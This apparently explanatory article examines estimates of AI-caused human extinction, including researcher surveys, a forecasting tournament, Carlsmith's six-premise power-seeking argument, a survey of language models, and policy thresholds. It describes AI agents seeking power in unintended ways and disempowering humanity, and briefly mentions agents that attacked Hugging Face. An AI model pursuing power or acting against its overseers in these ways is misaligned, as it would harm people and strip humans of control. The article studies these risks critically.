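The same probability can imply a much higher yearly risk if the period is shortened. The Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* correctly gives Hubinger's period as ten years, but the summary above the text says "this decade", which had only about four years left. If the risk were the same every year, a 10% chance would mean about 1% a year over ten years, but about 2.6% a year over four.

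Other warnings give no number. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher on OpenAI's board, wrote in September of a "meaningful risk" of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term. By November he saw a "reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or somebody would overthrow the government. Neither outcome would amount to extinction. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) calls the idea of an overthrow that soon an outlier, and says most people in AI safety think such extreme risks are more likely a few years away.

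Mother Jones attributes some of the new alarm to a METR report of 5 November, which concluded that AI development at Anthropic was going very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI. Outsiders can't check this because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence. Even if the conclusion is right, faster progress makes superintelligence more likely to arrive soon but doesn't show what a superintelligence would do.

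### Surveys of AI researchers

A survey of the whole field should give a fairer picture than the figures people choose to announce on social media. The best-known surveys come from AI Impacts, Katja Grace's research group. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) covers the October 2023 round, which 2,778 researchers answered. One question asked for the probability that AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 people who received this version gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is higher because a minority gave very high figures. The middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%.

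AI Impacts ran the next round in December 2024 but didn't publish the results until September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), it invited 19,874 researchers and about 10% replied. After AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake, 1,580 respondents remained. On the same question, the median answer was now 10% and the mean 18.3%.

The median doubled, but the mean rose by only two points. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a median can jump from 5% to 10% even when few of them have changed their minds. In 2023, 41% to 51% of respondents gave an estimate of at least 10%, depending on how AI Impacts phrased the question, according to IFLScience's *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity*. In the 2024 round, 51% did. These answers came long before the 2026 incidents, so they can't reflect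 them.

The low response rate is a bigger problem. One reader commented under Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) that only 15% of the people invited in 2023 had replied, and that researchers who weren't worried about AI might not have opened the survey. Suppose that the tenth who replied in 2024 gave a mean of 18.3% and everyone else would have given 5%. The mean for the whole group would then be about 6%:

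0.1 × 18.3% + 0.9 × 5% = 6.3%

Nobody knows what the researchers who didn't reply would have answered, so the true effect could be much smaller or go in the opposite direction. Grace says in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that misunderstandings have led people to underrate the survey's method. She and her colleagues checked for bias in 2023 and found that most groups of researchers had replied at similar rates. That is mildly reassuring, but AI Impacts could compare only characteristics it knew for everyone it invited, which didn't include how much they worried about AI. Portfolio adds that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less.

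Selection can have a much larger effect when people choose to attend an event. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of the audience at a Harvard event, which used a slightly altered version of the AI Impacts question. Before the event, the audience's mean answer was 50.5%, three times the researchers' figure.

### How the wording changes the answers

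The phrase "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" makes the AI Impacts results hard to use as estimates of extinction risk. Someone who gives extinction a 1% chance and permanent disempowerment without extinction a 9% chance would answer 10%. So would someone who gives extinction a 10% chance and thinks disempowerment without extinction is impossible. Nobody can tell from the answer which opinion a respondent holds, so it's wrong to report the 10% as researchers' estimate of extinction.

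Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* argues that questions framed this way promote the idea that AI threatens humanity. The survey's results partly support this. In 2023 AI Impacts asked another random group only about disasters caused by people's inability to control AI. The general question also covered these disasters, so they can't be more likely than the disasters it asked about. Yet the median was 10%, twice the median for the general question. Naming a cause probably made the disaster easier to imagine. When respondents instead divided 100% among five possible outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad, fewer (38%) gave the worst outcome at least 10%.

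The format of the answer can greatly change the estimate. In a public survey that accompanied the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, people who answered with a percentage gave a median of 2% for the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100. Those who were shown examples of very unlikely events and answered in the form "1 in X" gave a median of about 1 in 30 million. Specialists may be less suggestible, but the gap shows how little a single figure can mean when the person giving it has never had to use such small probabilities.

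Portfolio mentions a study in which only 3% of more than 4,000 AI researchers named existential risk as their main concern when asked an open question. This doesn't contradict the AI Impacts median, because a researcher can give the risk a 10% chance and still worry more about problems that seem certain.

High estimates often refer to disasters smaller than extinction. An outbreak that killed millions would be a catastrophe, but humanity would survive it. An Axios chart gives a 21.5% chance of catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities between 2025 and 2030. The figure comes from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which asked 272 experts, some of them self-nominated, how severe various harms would be. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that over 40% of the 103 researchers in a Cybernews survey gave at least a 10% chance to an AI catastrophe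 this century.

### A tournament that changed few minds

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, an American non-profit, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 89 superforecasters, who have records of accurate predictions on short-term questions, and 80 specialists in AI, nuclear weapons, disease and other risks. The tournament defined extinction as a fall in the world's population to below 5,000, which avoided the problem with disempowerment. The median superforecaster gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing extinction by 2100, and the median AI specialist gave it 3%, about eight times as much.

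Participants first made forecasts alone. They then discussed them in teams drawn from their own group, and finally in mixed teams, where the organizers rewarded persuasive arguments. After four months, the two groups' forecasts still differed widely.

The Institute tried again in 2023 with 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical. They spent eight weeks reading each other's arguments and looking for the source of their disagreement. The worried group's median for an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The groups gave much closer figures, 40% and 30%, for a broader set of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years. The sceptics mostly thought that AI would take longer to become dangerous and that people would have time to adapt.

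If one group sincerely estimated 20% and the other 0.12%, at least one of them is badly wrong, and outsiders could not tell which from the discussion. The average of the two estimates is about 10%, which hardly anyone in either group believed.

### How well the forecasters predicted AI progress

By 2025 the Institute could score some of the tournament's shorter-term questions. Both groups had underestimated AI progress. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance by then, and the AI specialists 8.6%. Across that question and three AI benchmarks, the superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and the specialists 24.6%.

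This is a reason to trust the superforecasters less on how quickly AI will improve. If dangerous AI arrives sooner than they expected, their 0.38% estimate may be too low. But accuracy in predicting test scores doesn't necessarily carry over to predicting whether people will lose control of a system. Over all the questions it could score, the Institute found no clear difference in accuracy between the two groups. It also found that people who predicted short-term events well gave similar estimates of extinction risk to the others.

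AI researchers' forecasts have problems too. In the 2024 AI Impacts survey, researchers expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but not to be able to do every occupation until 2098. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so the 56-year gap makes little sense. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites limited evidence that forecasters place human-level AI 15 to 25 years away no matter when they are asked. AI Impacts' figures don't fit that pattern well, since the expected wait shrank from 45 years in 2016 to 18 in 2024.

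Superforecasters also think AI will probably cause serious harm. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a panel estimated in May and June 2026 how likely AI was to cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70%, and the median expert gave 62%. The main disagreement in the tournament was therefore probably about how often a serious accident would lead to human extinction.

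### Carlsmith's six premises

Surveys show people's estimates but not how they reached them. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, explained his reasoning in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He broke the risk up to 2070 into six premises, much like those in the argument for extinction from superintelligence, and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones were true.

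| Premise | Carlsmith | Two factors raised | Two factors lowered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. People can affordably build AI agents that are highly capable, make plans and understand how power works | 65% | 65% | 65% |
| 2. People have strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 3. Agents that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than flawed ones that people would still want to use | 40% | 80% | 10% |
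| 4. Some agents in use seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 65% | 65% |
| 5. This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 80% | 10% |
| 6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| **All six** | **5%** | **21%** | **0.3%** |

The first total comes from multiplying the factors:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.051

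Changing only the third and fifth factors moves the total from 0.3% to 21%, and a reasonable person could accept any of the values used. In 2022 Carlsmith raised his own total to more than 10%. Open Philanthropy asked other researchers to review his report, and their totals ranged from 0.00002% (David Thorstad) to more than 77% (Nate Soares). The calculation estimates the probability of existential catastrophe, which need not kill everyone. To estimate the probability of extinction, Carlsmith would need a seventh premise, that everyone dies.

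Critics, including Soares, say that long chains like this understate the risk because people struggle to imagine that the earlier premises have come true, and so estimate each one as if it stood alone. Suppose controlling AI is equally likely to be easy or hard. If it's easy, premises 3 and 5 are both false. If it's hard, each has an 80% chance of being true. Each premise then has a 40% chance overall, which is Carlsmith's estimate for each. But if premise 3 is true, control must be hard, so premise 5 should get 80%, which raises the total from 5% to 10%.

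A chain of premises can also overstate the risk. Someone who knows nothing about a premise may write 50% because it feels neutral, and three such guesses multiply to 12.5%, however far-fetched the claim. The list may also leave out necessary conditions. For example, premise 4 involves a trillion dollars of damage, after which governments might well shut down the systems responsible. Carlsmith meant premise 5 to account for this, but it's easy to underestimate responses that nobody has planned yet.

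The exercise is still useful despite both criticisms, because it shows where people disagree and lets evidence change individual factors. For example, the agents that attacked Hugging Face are a reason to raise the third factor a little. But the 5% is a product of Carlsmith's six guesses rather than a measurement, so it is only as reliable as those guesses.

### Why 241 language models are not 241 opinions

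In November 2026 Julian Kauk, a psychologist at the University of Jena, put the AI Impacts question to 241 language models from 33 developers. His paper, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), reports a median answer of 10.0%. The middle 90% of the models gave answers between 3.5% and 15.8%, a much narrower range than the AI researchers' 0% to 70%.

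The models' close agreement is less impressive than it would be among 241 people who had examined the evidence separately, because language models learn from much of the same text. That text probably includes the AI Impacts surveys and many articles about them. Kauk used the survey's exact wording, which may have prompted the models to repeat its results. The models' explanations referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources 18% of the time. Companies also train models to give moderate answers on disputed subjects, and some models learn from the outputs of other models.

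Statisticians can estimate how much information is left when errors overlap. If n estimates have equally large errors, and the correlation between any two errors is ρ, their average is about as reliable as that of this many independent estimates:

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

If the correlation between the 241 models were 0.5, together they would provide about as much information as two independent models. Nobody has measured the correlation, and 0.5 is only an example. Even at 0.1, the 241 models would provide less information than ten independent ones.

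Kauk accepts that the answers are unlikely to be independent judgements. He also found that more expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher figures. The typical estimate rose from 7.0% among the cheapest models to 13.2% among the most expensive. This could mean that better models assess the danger more accurately, but their estimates may instead reflect more of what worried people write. Newer models' estimates were closer together than those of older models, but no higher. Kauk suggests training models without the published estimates to see whether they still give figures of about 10%, which could help separate these explanations.

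The models' agreement could also mislead people into thinking that experts agree, since nearly every chatbot would give them much the same answer about the risk. The models chose loss of control over AI as the most likely cause in 88% of answers and almost never chose malicious use. In the Cybernews survey, by contrast, 37.9% of researchers named malicious use as the main danger of the next ten years. The two questions differ, but the models' answers don't reflect the full range of human opinion.

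### Whether governments should use these numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor argued in a 2024 essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, that governments should ignore such figures. They say a probability can be estimated from past cases, from a theory or by personal judgement. An insurer can count past car crashes, and an astronomer can use the laws of physics to calculate whether an asteroid will hit the Earth. Human extinction by AI has no past cases and no comparable theory, which leaves personal judgement. Forecasters can show that their judgement is good on common events, but their accuracy scores are very weak evidence of skill on rare ones, because someone who says 0.1% for an event that almost never happens will score nearly the same as someone who says 1%.

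Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that governments that restrict what people may do owe them reasons they could accept, and that one expert's feeling that the risk is 10% isn't such a reason when another feels it's 0.01%. They prefer measures that would be worthwhile whatever the true risk is. RAND's Vermeer chose his recommendations on the same basis.

One reply is that decisions need some estimate, even if nobody writes it down. A government that does nothing about a risk is acting as if the risk were small or impossible to reduce. In a 2024 blog post, *In Continued Defense of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, Scott Alexander defended probabilities for one-off events as a clear way to say how likely something seems. "Unlikely" might mean 1% to one official and 30% to another, and they could agree on a policy without noticing the difference.

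How much the exact figure matters depends on the cost of the policy. US agencies value preventing one death at roughly $13 million when they assess regulations. At that rate, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth about $4.4 quadrillion. Suppose that a measure would cut the risk of extinction by a tenth:

- If it costs $10 billion, it is worth doing when the risk is above 0.002%.
- If it costs $10 trillion, as a long halt to AI development might, it is worth doing when the risk is above 2.3%.

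Most published estimates are above the first threshold, so a government could choose the cheap measure without deciding which of them is right. Thorstad's estimate is the exception. The second threshold lies between the superforecasters' 0.38% and the AI specialists' 3%, so the decision there would depend on which group the government believes, and neither has a track record on questions like this.

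The low first threshold also supports Narayanan and Kapoor, because by the same reasoning anyone who invents a way for humanity to end and gives it a 0.01% chance can justify spending billions. The assumption that a measure would cut the risk by a tenth is also a guess. The numbers are therefore useful for comparing assumptions and seeing which decisions depend on them, but too unreliable to justify a very expensive policy on their own.

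Public opinion is no easier to turn into a probability. In a Public First poll for Politico in September 2026, an average of 12% of people in six countries said that AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, while between 22% and 33% saw very little risk or none. The poll measures voters' fears, which governments have to take into account, but it isn't evidence about AI itself.

### Why extinction forecasts for animals are easier to check

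Biologists also give probabilities of extinction, and one of the five Red List criteria depends on them. Under that criterion, a species counts as Vulnerable if it has at least a 10% chance of dying out in the wild within 100 years, and as Endangered if it has at least a 20% chance within 20 years or five generations, whichever is longer. Hubinger's figure of more than 10% within a decade would make humans Vulnerable. IUCN lists humans as Least Concern and wouldn't change that because of a personal estimate, since assessors have to show the calculation behind a probability.

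Biologists usually estimate an animal's extinction risk from measured births, deaths and bad years. They simulate the population thousands of times on a computer and count how many simulations end with no animals left. In 2000 Barry Brook and colleagues tested this method on 21 well-studied populations. They gave the models the first half of each population's records and compared the predictions with the second half. The predicted risks of decline closely matched what had happened. The next year, Tim Coulson and colleagues objected that few threatened species have such good data, and that the method works only if future conditions resemble past ones.

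The forecast for the Birmingham darter doesn't meet this standard, because nobody has counted the fish for long enough. Species-year scores are harder to check than population forecasts, since they add up modelled losses from many places. But biologists can improve both with more fieldwork, and they can test a forecasting method on many species at once. If a method gives each of 100 species a 10% chance of extinction and 40 die out, the method is flawed.

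There is only one human species, and its survival would be weak evidence about whose forecast was better. Suppose one person gives human extinction by 2036 a 10% chance, another gives it 1%, and an observer thinks they are equally likely to be right. The first person is then giving survival a 90% chance and the second 99%. If people are still alive in 2036, the observer's confidence in the second person should rise only from 50% to about 52%.
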